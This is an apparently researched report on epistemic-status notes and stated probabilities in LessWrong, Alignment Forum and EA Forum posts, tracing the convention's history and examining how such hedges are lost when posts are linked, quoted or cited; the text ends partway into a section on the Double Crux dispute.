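# Epistemic-Status Notes and Stated Credences in Alignment Forum Writing, and Whether They Survive Citation

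## The convention and where it came from

An epistemic-status note is a short statement of how confident the author is in a post, why, and how much work went into it. It usually appears at the top. Writers on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that host much of the informal discussion of AI risk, often use these notes. Many of these writers also attach explicit probabilities to their claims. When other people link to, quote or summarise the posts, or copy their numbers into tables, they may leave out these signs of doubt. In this report, "marker" means any such sign, whether a note, label or number.

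*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a long post from early 2026, is about how much work it will take to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people want them to. The title ends with "(My Opinionated Answer)", and the line below it reads "Epistemic status: We really need to know." A summary follows under the heading TL;DR ("too long; didn't read").

The "Epistemic status" note is a joke, giving a remark about why the question matters where a regular reader would expect a statement of confidence. The useful information is in the title and the summary. The word "Opinionated" in the title signals that other informed people might answer differently. The summary describes the method, which is to compare the person-years that went into earlier engineering efforts. It then gives the result, hedged with "seems" and "probably", that AI safety looks harder than steam-engine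 safety and less hard than the Apollo programme. The author guesses that the field is "about 10%–20% done".

That figure is an estimate of how much of the work is finished, though an unfamiliar reader could easily mistake it for a probability. The summary's only indication of how sure the author is that the true share lies between 10% and 20% is the word "guesstimate".

LessWrong is a community blog that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. One user, Seth Gibson, describes it as largely an attempt to work out community values that encourage accurate beliefs. Its discussions have shifted towards AI, and a newcomer in *Open Thread Winter 2025/26* had the impression that most people there wanted to discuss little else. The same team runs the narrower Alignment Forum, which carries technical work on alignment. Only approved members can post there directly, but every post also appears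 on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can comment. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, for example, is on both sites. The EA Forum, which shares the convention and many of the writers, belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good.

Some of these writers state their confidence as a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A writer whose credence in a claim is 20% thinks it has a one in five chance of being true. Calibration is how closely credences match outcomes. A forecaster who gives 20% to each of fifty claims is well calibrated at that level if about ten turn out true, and much too doubtful if twenty-five do. The outcome of a single claim is very little evidence of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see about one in five of their 20% claims come true. Good calibration also doesn't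 require much knowledge, since anyone can be well calibrated about a fair coin by giving 50% to heads on every toss.

### From muflax to LessWrong

The history that later writers acknowledge starts on the personal website of the pseudonymous blogger muflax. *Epistemic State* (muflax, 2011), itself marked "believed", explains why every page on the site carried such a marker. muflax had changed views since writing some of the older texts and didn't want to delete them, but worried that without a marker someone "might think I still endorsed them". The marker recorded whether muflax still believed a text, believed it in part, or had never believed it. The markers also forced muflax to notice changes of mind, which muflax considered valuable.

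Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist with a very large personal site, adopted the device and changed its vocabulary. Gwern says in *About This Website* that the idea is stolen from muflax. Gwern kept muflax's labels for pages that make no ordinary claims ("log", "emotional", "fiction") but replaced the belief words with a confidence tag, chosen from eight labels ranging from "certain" to "impossible". Other tags record how complete a page is and, on a scale from 0 to 10, how important its topic is. A page can therefore be finished, important and "unlikely". Gwern defends writing such pages because a long shot may be worth studying if the potential benefit is large.

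The eight words come from intelligence analysis, where people had worried about this for decades. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, written for the CIA, opens with a briefing officer pointing to a spot on a map. He says that there is a new airfield there, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that it is "possible" the country will build it into its system of strategic bases. Kent wanted analysts to use a few such expressions consistently, but they didn't. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, examined the key judgments of these formal US assessments from the 1950s to the 2000s and found that the wording varied widely and was rarely consistent. The most common word was "will", with more than 700 occurrences, which Kesselman thought a poor choice because intelligence analysis should never deal in certainties. The thesis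 ends by proposing a ranked list of estimative words, each with a range of odds.

Gwern's list has one fewer entry than Kesselman's, apparently because of a copying error. In the comments on DataPacRat's LessWrong post about stating probabilities, *Thinking Bayesianically, with Lojban*, a commenter who planned to apply a consistent scale across gwern.net (almost certainly Gwern) copied out Kesselman's list with eight entries. Someone pointed out in reply that "almost certain" was missing and some of the numbers were wrong, and gave a list of nine.

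| Word | Range in the nine-row list | Range in the eight-row copy |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 86–99% | (missing) |
| Highly likely | 71–85% | 86–99% |
| Likely | 56–70% | 56–70% |
| Chances a little better [or less] | 46–55% | 46–55% |
| Unlikely | 31–45% | 31–45% |
| Highly unlikely | 16–30% | 13–30% |
| Remote | 1–15% | 1–15% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% |

Gwern's page still lists eight words, without percentages. A reader who sees "highly likely" there and looks it up in the full list will find 71–85%, but Gwern may have meant something above 86%. Gwern also replaced the clumsy middle phrase with "possible". Another commenter in the same thread objected that "possible" is a weak label for a coin-flip because people use it for anything that isn't impossible. The blogger Issa Rice later adopted the same eight words in *Belief*, credited both Gwern and muflax,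 and called the words self-explanatory.

The convention reportedly passed next to Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed a built-in status field for LessWrong, and a user called quanticle commented that Alexander took the idea from Gwern, who took it from muflax. According to quanticle, Alexander replaced the fixed list with free text and used it mainly as a disclaimer on wildly speculative posts. Other writers then used the free text to be witty, and "We really need to know" is a late example. Gwern has acknowledged taking the idea from muflax, but the claim that Alexander took it from Gwern rests on quanticle's recollection, with no source given.

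It is easier to believe that Alexander made the notes popular, since several people say so independently. The designer Maggie Appleton, in *Epistemic Disclosure*, counts Alexander among the earliest well-known bloggers to use them. Another commenter on Raemon's proposal, Gordon Seidoh Worley, disliked the notes partly because they felt like copying something Alexander does. By then the notes were common enough on LessWrong for people to argue about regulating them, and they had begun to spread outside the community. The blogger Chris Krycho added a status field to a personal site and, in *Epistemic Status*, named LessWrong, Slate Star Codex and Sarah Constantin's blog as sources of the idea.

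The purpose of the notes shifted. muflax used the marker to tell readers whether the author still stood behind an old text. Gwern uses the tag to rate the text itself, by how well supported it is or how likely its ideas are to be right. Rice's page preserves an earlier, nearly identical version of Gwern's explanation, which calls the tag "belief" instead of "confidence". Rice finds the tags most useful on a page that is interesting but shaky, to tell readers not to take it very seriously. Devon Zuegel writes in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* about keeping a finished essay in a folder for years because the arguments against its thesis seemed as good as those for it. Zuegel then noticed in a conversation how easy it was to share the idea and state the doubt with it, and saw that a blog post could do the same.

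Losing a marker therefore has a different effect in each case. Without muflax's markers, readers credit muflax with opinions muflax has given up. Zuegel considered the essay fit to publish only with the note attached, so anyone who shares it without the note passes on something Zuegel had declined to say.

### Confidence, grounds and effort

A note can state how confident the author is, the grounds for that confidence (such as a job in the field or a single small sample), and the effort spent, usually in hours. The EA Forum explainer *Epistemic status* collects twelve real notes, most of which mix these. One begins "Pretty confident", and its author then admits to enthusiasm close to partisanship. Another gives grounds at length: a year in a junior role at a consulting company, five projects, each for a different client, and supportive feedback from a handful of other consultants. A third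 is almost entirely about effort, listing around five hours on the original work and around three more on editing.

Writers often give the same information without the label "epistemic status". In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Thomas Kwa lists limitations of the "time horizon", a well-known measure of AI progress from the evaluation group METR. The measure expresses what AI systems can do in terms of the human labour they can replace. Kwa mentions being a main author of the paper that introduced it (grounds) and says the list is whatever came to mind in a few hours (effort).

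People disagree about whether "epistemic status" properly means a writer's confidence or the reasons for it. One commenter on LessWrong holds that it means the reasons. On this view, "This is written in textbooks of the field" is a perfectly good status even though it gives no probability, and readers will draw different conclusions from it depending on how much they trust the textbooks. The commenter also imagines two people who make firm and opposite claims about physics. Learning that one is a physics professor and the other has only thought about physics on their own gives readers information they couldn't get from the firmness of the claims.

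Gibson disagreed, pointing out that the explainer borrows its definition from Urban Dictionary, and that this definition begins with how confident the author is. Gibson also found that ten of the explainer's twelve examples mention a level of confidence or uncertainty. That count is generous, because only seven of the twelve use a word such as "confident", "uncertain" or "plausible" about their claims. In the rest, the reader has to infer doubt from phrases like "off-the-cuff". None gives a probability that the post is right, which Gibson conceded is normal.

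Usage therefore doesn't settle the disagreement. Nearly all twelve notes include something about grounds, effort or bias, and more than half also include a level of confidence. Gwern's definition was already ambiguous, since it covers both "how well-supported the essay is" and "how likely it is the overall ideas are right", and a well-supported essay on a hard question can still be more likely wrong than right. But the commenter who insists on grounds has a point about citation, because readers can use grounds to judge a claim for themselves. A bare "fairly confident" is useful only to the extent that they trust the author, and someone who meets the claim third-hand may not know who the author was.

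### Whole documents and single claims

All the notes and tags described so far are document-level markers, which apply to a whole text and are placed apart from its individual claims. Claim-level markers, such as "probably" or "I'd put this at 20%", appear in or next to the sentence they qualify.

DataPacRat devised an extreme form of claim-level marking in Lojban, a constructed language with a grammar modelled on formal logic. Lojban already has small words that show how a speaker knows something ("I observe", "I conclude"). DataPacRat invented another, *bei'e*, to show how strongly the speaker believes it. It expresses a credence *p* in decibels, calculated as 10 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Even odds are 0 decibels, and odds of ten to one, a credence of about 91%, are 10. The scale shows that raising a credence by one percentage point takes more evidence near certainty. Going from 50% to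 51% adds 0.17 decibels, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 3.

One reader objected that estimating a probability for every sentence would make writing too slow, or else produce arbitrary figures like 80% for nearly everything. DataPacRat replied that the tags were optional and that their whole purpose was practice. The objection gets some support from an EA Forum user who put a probability on every major claim of a new blog, with a script to hide the numbers behind a popup, but got annoyed and stopped after three posts.

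A document-level note takes far less effort and lets the author write plainly below it. Raemon recalled a post by Sarah Constantin that sounded much more confident than Constantin was. When readers complained, Constantin said that policing each sentence for modesty made it harder to think. Raemon proposed to "separate out the expression of confidence from the writing". The house rules in Gwern (2026), *Style Guide*, similarly prescribe declarative, "unhedged" prose, but with Kesselman's words wherever the text gives a probability. However, a sentence quoted from such a page without the note that qualified it can read as a flat assertion.

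The explainer *Epistemic status* warns that readers may accept a post's conclusions despite a disclaimer at the top, and advises authors who are very uncertain to say so repeatedly in the body. It also suggests separate notes for separate sections, which falls between the two levels. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, does much of this in the body text. The author says which models the observations come from, and adds that their own way of using AI probably makes the problems more visible. The title is also hedged, so a link that gives only the title still includes "seem" and "to me".

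Anyone who copies a sentence containing a credence copies the credence too, unless they edit it out. An epistemic-status note is at the top of the page, so they have to copy it separately. Readers would lose nothing if the note in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* were left out, because it is a joke and the doubt is in the summary.

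## What the notes say, and attempts to standardise them

How much a citation loses by omitting the note depends on what the note says. Lizka Vaintrob's August 2022 explainer for the EA Forum, *Epistemic status*, has thirteen examples. The table sorts them by the kind of information they give. Some notes belong in several rows, and a few placements are debatable. The last column has wording that someone citing a post with such a note could use to pass the information on.

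| What the note reports | Notes | Example | Words for a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 7 | "Pretty confident" | "is pretty confident that" |
| Expertise or evidence | 4 | One small random sample and one source of hard data | "going by one small sample and one dataset" |
| Effort | 4 | About 40 hours of research and writing | "in a post that took about 40 hours" |
| Bias | 2 | "highly motivated reasoning" in favour of vegetarianism or veganism | "arguing as an advocate" |
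| Review | 2 | Supportive feedback from a handful of other consultants | "with some support from colleagues" |
| Scope or type of text | 2 | Mainly about university groups | "in university groups" |
| Joke | 1 | "Divine revelation" | None needed |

Every serious kind of epistemic-status note fits into a clause, so lack of space isn't much of an excuse for dropping one. Notes that mix several kinds are harder to cite, because a sentence with three or four of these clauses is hard to read and the citing writer has to choose which to keep.

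Scope is probably the most important detail to keep, because the claim changes without it. In the note about university groups, the author is less sure that the post applies to city or national groups, and warns that its percentages for how much organisers market their groups, and how much they should, are rough estimates. Someone who cites one of those figures for effective altruism groups in general makes a claim the author didn't. Leaving out the 40 hours does less harm, because the claim stays the same and readers only have less to judge it by.

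Confidence is the easiest part of a note to pass on, but people understand the words for it differently. Gibson tells how President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff about the planned invasion of Cuba. They gave it a "fair chance" and Kennedy went ahead. Someone explained only later that this meant about one in three.

In one of the seven notes on confidence, the author is "uncertain" and says they took out most of the weasel words for clarity. As with Gwern's unhedged pages, even an exact quotation can overstate the author's confidence if it leaves out the note.

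### Two notes worked through

One author in Vaintrob's list says that engaging with the Forum is their job, and that they showed the argument to a few people, who all agreed. One was surprised that the problem existed. The author says they are therefore "more confident than usual."

That last sentence is the easiest to quote but the least useful, because a stranger doesn't know how confident the author usually is. A citation can mention the job and the agreement in one clause, such as "according to someone who works on the Forum and checked the argument with a few people". But that clause leaves out the surprise, which is the only hint in the note that the problem may be less common than the author thinks. Adding it would make the citation nearly as long as the note.

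The other example, a post in *Tim Hua's Shortform* (a running thread of brief posts on LessWrong), is about the danger of overconfident AI systems. It ends with an unlabelled note in brackets. Hua writes there that the point was concrete enough to post quickly, that Hua hopes to develop it later, and that Hua is "fairly confident in the core claims here".

A citing writer could use "Hua is fairly confident that" for the post's core claims, but would have to judge which claims are core. In a second note, Hua later wrote that the post had drawn more discussion than expected, that readers' agreement votes were slightly negative, and that a follow-up was planned, called "I [still/no longer] think overconfident AIs are a big problem". Any earlier citation that described Hua as "fairly confident" was now out of date.

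A user called Pattern, commenting on Raemon's 2018 proposal for a status field, listed updates such as a prediction coming true or failing, an expert changing the author's mind, and the idea turning out to have a name already. Pattern also sorted the notes into categories, some of which have little to do with confidence, such as legal disclaimers and warnings that a post contains politics or difficult mathematics.

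A credence stated within a sentence can also go out of date. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* revisits a talk given about two years earlier, in early 2024, on why alignment might be hard. One reason was that pre-trained models, which have learned from large amounts of text but had no further training, might become misaligned just by getting bigger. The author "gave a 5 − 10% chance" of this being a catastrophic problem. A writer who copies the sentence keeps the past tense along with the number, but one who enters "5–10%" in a table next to the author's name presents a credence from 2024 as current.

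### Vaintrob's advice

*Epistemic status* recommends including possible biases, qualifications, the effort put into the post, and who gave feedback and what they said. It also recommends giving the author's main reasons for the belief, which may not be the ones that take up most of the post. Vaintrob imagines an author who lists some data but believes the conclusion mostly because of personal experience. Without a note saying so, someone citing the post would naturally present the data as the author's reason, and a critic could refute the data without changing the author's mind.

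Knowing people's reasons also helps prevent information cascades, in which people defer to one another until a belief looks better supported than it is. In Vaintrob's example, B believes something only because A does. C sees that both believe it and adopts the belief, and A and B become more confident when they see that C agrees. All three are relying on A, who may have had a single piece of evidence. If B had noted that the belief came from A, C would not have counted it twice. Citations can have the same effect if three posts repeat one estimate and a fourth writer counts them as three sources.

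In the explainer, Vaintrob suggests section-level notes and repetition in the body, and also advises authors to link the phrase "epistemic status" to an explanation, because newcomers may find it disorienting at the very top of a post. Vaintrob adds in a section-level note that this harm is real but perhaps not very big. Some authors do link to the explainer. About thirty incoming links are listed under it, including some from comments and a few duplicates. Five are from LessWrong posts of March and April 2025 about "lock-in", the risk that some feature of the world becomes permanent. Another is from an October 2024 LessWrong post called "somebody explain the word 'epistemic' to me".

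Two commenters wanted to change the format. One would replace the jargon with "How sure I am of this". The other offered a template of ten headings, meant more for reports and essays than for speculative posts. The headings include the author's track record, their beliefs before and after writing, and how far readers should change their own minds. At the suggested lengths, the note would be ten to sixteen sentences long. It would help readers of the post, but anyone citing the post would have to summarise the note as well as the argument.

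The explainer's own note starts with a joke at the top of the page, "…hang on a second", and continues in a footnote. There, Vaintrob isn't sure of having found the right reasons and says that the people who read a draft may not endorse everything in it. Anyone who copied only the top of the page would leave out both caveats.

Most of the examples express a lot of doubt. Vaintrob isn't calling for more notes, but would like more posts in which authors commit to their claims when they really believe them.

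### Notes as permission to publish

Notes may also affect which posts get published. The essay that Zuegel kept unpublished for years used Singapore to argue that totalitarian government may make sense in very small states. Zuegel had researched the essay and thought it well written, but leaned towards the opposite view.

After that essay, Zuegel put notes on most new posts and got a lot of praise for it. Zuegel found the praise funny because the notes had started as a "hack" for publishing half-baked ideas. They also gave Zuegel an excuse for rougher prose. The post describing this began as a dictated stream of consciousness, and Zuegel rated it "low-to-medium effort" in its note. But Zuegel also thinks the notes help readers find the step they disagree with and let authors try out an odd idea without tying their identity to it.

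Rice once made a similar point by asking a critic of the notes whether they would prefer that such posts not be published. If Zuegel and Rice are right, many posts with notes are ones their authors would otherwise have held back.

### The 2018 proposal

Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, proposed in August 2018 to add the epistemic status to the form for submitting posts. Authors would have a box for free text and a menu with these options:

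- **Exploratory**, for brainstorming and other early ideas, which critics should treat in the same playful spirit.
- **My Best Guess**, for ideas that the author is fairly sure are good and wants people to criticise seriously.
- **Authoritative**, for strong or clear-cut claims that the author believes are well supported by evidence others can check.
- **Empty**, for older posts and anything that doesn't fit.

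The labels show how confident the author is and what sort of criticism commenters should offer. Raemon wanted LessWrong to earn a reputation for sound reasoning while leaving room for loose early thinking. Raemon labelled the proposal itself "My best guess", adding that after conversations with two or three people it "felt good to each of us".

quanticle, the user who traced the convention from muflax to Scott Alexander, supported the menu but not unrestricted free text. The original purpose, on this account, was to let people compare how confident they were, and standard words make that quick. They would also let the site's software filter posts. Free text had produced statuses like "Casual", which quanticle mostly ignored as a chance for authors to show how witty they were. One of quanticle's friends had filled an entire Tumblr blog with statuses that had nothing epistemic about them. Raemon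 had noticed more of these jokes too, and remarked that they are only funny while they are in the minority. quanticle would accept about 140 characters of explanation if authors had to choose a label first, and habryka, also on the team, said this was roughly the plan.

Vladimir_Nesov objected that a menu loses nuance, like a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong. A free-text field keeps the nuance, but it only reminds people to write a note, which can be done without a field. quanticle replied that losing nuance is bad for the writer but good for the reader.

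Adam Zerner thought that readers could learn plenty from the casual wording. To Zerner, "casual" suggested that the author had done little research and got little feedback. Because the author claimed neither confidence nor particular doubt, Zerner would assume their confidence was somewhere in the middle. Said Achmiz answered that such inferences depend on a shared culture, which Achmiz often lacked despite having been a reader since before LessWrong existed. Achmiz argued that free-form notes suit a close-knit community that wants to stay that way, but not writing meant for the public. Zerner thought that much of the necessary culture is very widely shared. For example, most people understand that someone who answers "How are you?" with "good" and then goes quiet doesn't want to chat.

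Achmiz's argument is stronger when it comes to citation, since a citation often reaches people who know neither the author nor the site. Even on LessWrong, a user called Slider said in the thread that the notes were confusing and made it hard to take part. But Nesov's worry about nuance is also justified. ESRogs asked whether Raemon had tried the labels on existing posts, and Raemon hadn't. Vaintrob's thirteen notes allow a rough trial. Most would probably be labelled "Exploratory" or "My Best Guess", and none is clearly "Authoritative". These short labels are easy to repeat and would have conveyed the level of confidence, but they would have left out the admission of motivated reasoning and the limit to university groups.

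Two practical points from the thread also affect what people see outside the post. Chris_Leong had started putting notes after the first paragraph because a note at the top used up the preview meant to attract readers. Raemon pointed out that several prominent authors, including Scott Alexander, wrote mainly on their own sites, so their posts would arrive on LessWrong with the field empty.

LessWrong appears never to have built a separate field for epistemic status. *Norms and features for the Forum*, a May 2022 post by technicalities listed on the EA Forum's *Community epistemic health* page, asked for such a text box and estimated that it would take authors two minutes per post. The two sites share a codebase, as *How ForumMagnum builds communities of inquiry* explains, so the EA Forum could easily have switched on the field if LessWrong had built it. The joke note on *How Hard a Problem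 is Alignment?* in early 2026 was ordinary text typed into the post.

### Probabilities attached to claims

In the same thread, Raemon mentioned a companion idea called "claims", modelled on Arbital, a planned successor to Wikipedia that closed in 2017. Claims were statements in a post to which the author and other users could attach probabilities. Raemon thought they were the better place for explicit confidence. LessWrong has built this feature twice.

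The first version came out in November 2020, when LessWrong and Ought, the organisation behind the forecasting tool Elicit, announced it in *Embedded Interactive Predictions on LessWrong*. An author typed a yes-or-no question on Elicit's site and pasted the link into a post, where readers could click to add a probability. The developers hoped authors would make their claims more concrete and give a confidence level for each. The EA Forum had the feature by December 2020, according to *Forum update* (2020). In December 2021 a LessWrong user reviewing the announcement found that the page for creating questions was down. The reviewer liked the idea but had wanted to add predictions from LessWrong's own editor. Ought later shut down the service behind the feature, and LessWrong kept the existing questions in read-only form.

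The second version of LessWrong's prediction feature, as the reviewer had asked, let a user highlight a sentence in a comment and click a crystal-ball icon to turn it into a prediction (habryka, 2024, *2025 Prediction Thread*). *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (February 2025) describes this as bringing back the old feature, since Arbital's claims and LessWrong's predictions were nearly identical. habryka didn't want site-wide scoring, so that people wouldn't have to worry too much about exact definitions.

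These probabilities can come from readers as well as the author. One of habryka's questions was whether the best AI model would reach 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025. About fifty users answered, with credences from 5% to 85%. Habryka wasn't among them, so someone citing the question could report how much people disagreed but not what habryka believed.

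The numbers are also easy to lose when a post is copied. jimrandomh, one of the developers, explained that the stored text of a post contains only a placeholder with the word "Prediction" and an identifying code. A program that copies this text will miss the question and the probabilities unless it is written to request them separately. Probabilities have already been lost from a copy of Arbital on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. According to a comment on the import announcement, that copy kept the articles available for years but left out the probabilities on Arbital's claims.

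Claim-by-claim tools may also go against how people like to discuss ideas. A commenter on *How I see knowledge aggregation* thought that people mostly engage with ideas through conversations and essays, and that a list of separate claims leaves out much of the context. The commenter called this view "not-very-well-supported", but if correct it would help explain why the typed note has outlasted the first prediction feature.

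### How common the notes are

Nobody seems to have published a count of the posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum that carry an epistemic-status note. Vaintrob calls the notes common on the EA Forum but gives no figure.

The closest attempt is a project by Matt Brooks and two colleagues, who collected every EA Forum post and comment from 2024 and 2025. One colleague, Alejandro Botas, had a language model grade every fourth post for qualities such as reasoning and use of evidence, but not for whether it had an epistemic-status note. Brooks also gave a model a million tokens of forum text and had it write a report on the forum's "egregore", an occult term for a group mind. The report lists "epistemic status" and "low confidence" among "ritualistic displays of humility" that protect authors from criticism. This claim resembles quanticle's 2018 complaint, but the report gives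 no figures to support it, and asking a model to describe a forum's group mind encourages sweeping statements.

Counting the notes would be fairly easy, at least for the EA Forum. *Cleaned EA Forum data for your interest and enjoyment* provides the text of posts in a table with one row per post, and *eaforum 260506*, a dataset on Hugging Face, includes posts from as recently as March 2026. A search for "epistemic status" would give a first estimate, but it would include jokes and posts that only discuss the phrase, and it would miss unlabelled notes like Hua's. A person would need to read a sample to correct for these errors. Measuring how often the notes survive citation would also require matching each post with the places that cite it.

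## Arguments and testimony on whether readers keep the notes

Whether a reader sees an epistemic-status note depends partly on how the post reaches them. For each common route, the table shows what usually happens to a note at the top of the post and to a credence inside a sentence.

| Route | Note at the top | Credence inside a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Bare link | Visible only after a click | Visible only after a click, unless it is in the title |
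| Link preview | Usually visible | Visible only in the opening lines |
| Quotation | Missing, unless the quoter adds it | Stays, unless the quoter cuts it |
| Newsletter digest | Depends on whoever writes the digest | Depends on whoever writes the digest |
| Academic reference | Missing | Missing, unless the citing sentence repeats it |
| Audio version | Comes first | Comes in its place, but is hard to find again |
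| Cross-post | Stays | Stays |

Epistemic-status notes and stated credences are most likely to be lost when someone shares a post as a bare link. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist with about 2.7 million Twitter followers, told the effective altruism careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that most people on Twitter don't click through links. They see a title and perhaps a remark from whoever shared it. Unless the title includes a hedge, they learn nothing about how confident the author was.

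A preview can keep an epistemic-status note and cut the claims it applies to. The page for *Sarah Cheng's quick takes* on the EA Forum has a preview of a post about allocating resources, which its author had copied from Substack. The preview includes the whole note, in which the author admits to having puzzled over the subject for a long time and still being unsure of the answers. It then breaks off in the second word of the summary, so someone who read only the preview would know that the author was unsure, but not what the author thought. Another preview on the page, for a post about mental health, opens with claims. The first sentence keeps its "may", but the text stops halfway through a forecast, at "is expected to", so any later qualification is missing.

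Quotation can keep an author's words but change what they refer to. In the same interview, Klein described how the economist Larry Summers, while in government, kept asking colleagues to put a probability on whatever they were saying. Klein then complained about people pulling probabilities like 20%, 30% and 70% "out of thin air". An EA Forum user who quoted the passage cut the sentences about Summers, so Klein seems to be accusing writers who put notes on their posts.

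The EA Forum sends out a digest of the previous week's best posts every Wednesday, according to its *New start here*. A digest of titles works like a set of bare links, and a digest of summaries keeps the markers only if the summariser includes them. Either way, readers see the recommendation before the author's doubts. An academic reference has even less room. It usually gives only the author, title, date and address, so any doubt has to go in the citing sentence.

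LessWrong publishes audio narrations of all its curated posts and of every post with at least 125 karma, the site's vote score. Listeners hear a note at the top of a post before the rest of it, and if they want to check the note half an hour later, they have to go back and find it. The podcast's listing for habryka's *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* also reproduces the post's opening lines, where a note would appear if the post had one.

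Cross-posts preserve the notes best, because authors type them as ordinary text and copy them with the rest of the post. The separate box that *Norms and features for the Forum* asked for might have made this less reliable, since the other site would have needed a matching box. But if the author revises the note on one site, as Hua did, the other site still has the old one.

### The thread under an EA Forum post

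The comments on *Should you familiarize yourself with the literature before writing an EA Forum post?* contain the most direct argument about whether notes work. The author's hunch was that people should blog about a subject even if they haven't read the research. One worry was that because a blog post is easier to read than a journal paper, it might reach more people and influence their decisions more than it deserved. The author thought writers could reduce this risk by adding an epistemic status. In the post's own note, the author explains only that the post began as a comment and seemed to be of general interest.

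One commenter thought that disclaimers "don't work" for limiting the harm people do by saying wrong things, especially on political subjects, where overconfidence comes naturally. The commenter argued that people remember a claim but forget where it came from (source amnesia), and that how much Scott Alexander hedges a post doesn't seem to have much to do with how widely people cite it later.

The point about Alexander is weaker than it looks, because the number of citations doesn't show how people describe the posts they cite. If a hundred people link to a tentative post and all of them call it tentative, the note has worked. To find out whether Alexander's notes fail, someone would have to compare descriptions of his hedged posts with descriptions of his confident ones.

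One commenter asked in a reply for evidence of source amnesia. The commenter had found an abstract suggesting that healthy people remember roughly where they learned something but forget the details, and it was unclear whether an epistemic-status note is one of those details. The commenter also questioned whether readers need to remember the note. A reader who sees it may decide that "these are just ideas to play with," remember what follows as speculation, and still treat it that way after forgetting the note. Some posts might even spread further because people enjoy playing with new ideas and know they are doing so.

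This could be true of people who saw the note, but people who only see the claim quoted elsewhere won't know it was speculative unless the person quoting it also mentions the doubt.

The reply then gave source amnesia as a reason to post more. If people forget sources that thoroughly, they take Facebook posts as seriously as research papers, so anything better than what effective altruists usually read on a subject would be worth posting on the Forum.

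Another commenter, MichaelA, cited psychology experiments in which warnings reduced the influence of false information but didn't eliminate it. MichaelA concluded that notes have "some value" but don't make it completely safe to post unchecked claims. The same text appears in *Potential downsides of EA's epistemic norms (which overall seem great to me)*. MichaelA also worried that when a writer conscientiously lists reasons for doubt, outsiders might make the opposite mistake and give weak counterarguments too much weight.

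Someone else in the thread thought that a quick idea offered with low confidence doesn't need much background reading, because anyone who wants to take it more seriously can do the research and report back. This works only if readers know that the author's confidence was low.

The commenter who started the argument then admitted to having no sources, and doubted that studies would have settled much because they could fail to apply in too many ways. The belief came mostly from experience. The commenter was "pretty sure" of having seen LessWrong and Slate Star Codex posts cited as more authoritative than their disclaimers suggested, but couldn't remember which posts. The commenter found this ironic and promised to keep looking, but no examples appear in the thread. The original comment began "It seems clear to me", so quoting it without the follow-up overstates the commenter's confidence.

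### Posts that earn more trust than their notes

Even if someone had found the examples, they might not have been mistakes. In another reply in the thread, a commenter pointed out that a post with a weak epistemic status may become popular and survive a lot of scrutiny, so that its "de facto" status could reasonably be higher than the one stated at the top. The commenter also saw a risk that none of those readers knew of the research that contradicted the post. One solution might be to pay someone to review the literature behind tentative posts that have become popular and seem likely to affect decisions.

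Popularity is a poor measure of scrutiny, though. In *Banning Said Achmiz*, habryka describes threads in which fewer people vote on each successive reply. By about the third level, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a very small group of highly active users. Where this happens, the scores reflect only what a few people thought of the criticism. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since habryka was describing one commenter's threads while making a case against that commenter.

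A writer who thinks a post deserves more trust than its note suggests can say who checked it and what they found. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the post held up under criticism or someone just left out the note.

### Notes that make an argument more convincing

Klein's main criticism was that readers may notice a note and trust the argument more because of it. Klein described Alexander and others putting "epistemic status, 60%" above 5,000 words of very aggressive argument. Readers might take the note as a reason for caution, or they might conclude that such a rational and self-critical person must be right. Klein thought numbers within the text could mislead in the same way, because "1 in 30" looks much more convincing to many readers than "a low but real chance".

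If so, a citation that keeps the author's credence can still mislead. The number is easy to copy, but a reader who doesn't know how the author arrived at it may mistake a guess for a measurement.

Klein presented this as a pitfall and had no evidence for it beyond experience. The 60% is unusual for an epistemic-status note. It is reasonable to think better of an author who admits to a 40% chance of being wrong, but it would be a mistake to become more than 60% sure of the claim because the author seemed careful. Asking readers for their own probability would show whether they make this mistake.

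The EA Forum user who quoted Klein suggested that authors report how their credence has changed, for instance from 30% to 50% after reading about a subject, to show how strong they found the new evidence. Another user commented that they would prefer authors to name whatever is most likely to prove them wrong. They gave the example of a writer who favours work on AI over global public health, but whose case depends on a "fast takeoff" (a very rapid rise in AI capabilities), which the writer is only 60% confident will happen.

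This commenter's reason was that many arguments in effective altruism already contain a probability. Someone who supports an AI project because it has a 1% chance of saving trillions of lives has already allowed for the 99% chance of failure. It isn't clear what another percentage for the whole argument would mean.

Both suggestions give readers more information than a bare 60%, but they are easier to misreport. Someone filling in a table would probably keep the 50% and leave out the 30%. They might also apply the 60% to the conclusion about AI and public health, when the writer meant it only for fast takeoff.

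### False comfort for authors

Vaintrob warns that readers may accept a post's conclusions despite a disclaimer, and that authors who add one may feel they have dealt with the problem. Readers are especially likely to defer to someone with expertise or status. Vaintrob doesn't think deferring is always bad, but thinks people should know when they are doing it and why.

Zuegel and Rice suggest that notes also encourage people to publish shakier posts. If so, this false comfort would do more harm, because other people then pass on those posts without the notes.

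Repeating the doubt in the body, as Vaintrob advises, can be tiresome. In *Benito's Shortform Feed* on LessWrong, one writer expected that adding "a whole chunk of sentences" about epistemic status would feel clunky. Someone in the discussion adapted a phrase from French, "I am considering the possibility that X", which is short enough to use often and is included whenever the full sentence is quoted.

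### The Double Crux dispute

Readers who see the note can also disagree about what it means for them. Raemon wrote a LessWrong post asking why Double Crux hadn't caught on. In this method, two people who disagree look for a question of fact whose answer would change both their minds. In a note at the top, Raemon described the post as "Thinking out loud, not necessarily endorsed" and hoped it would prompt discussion.

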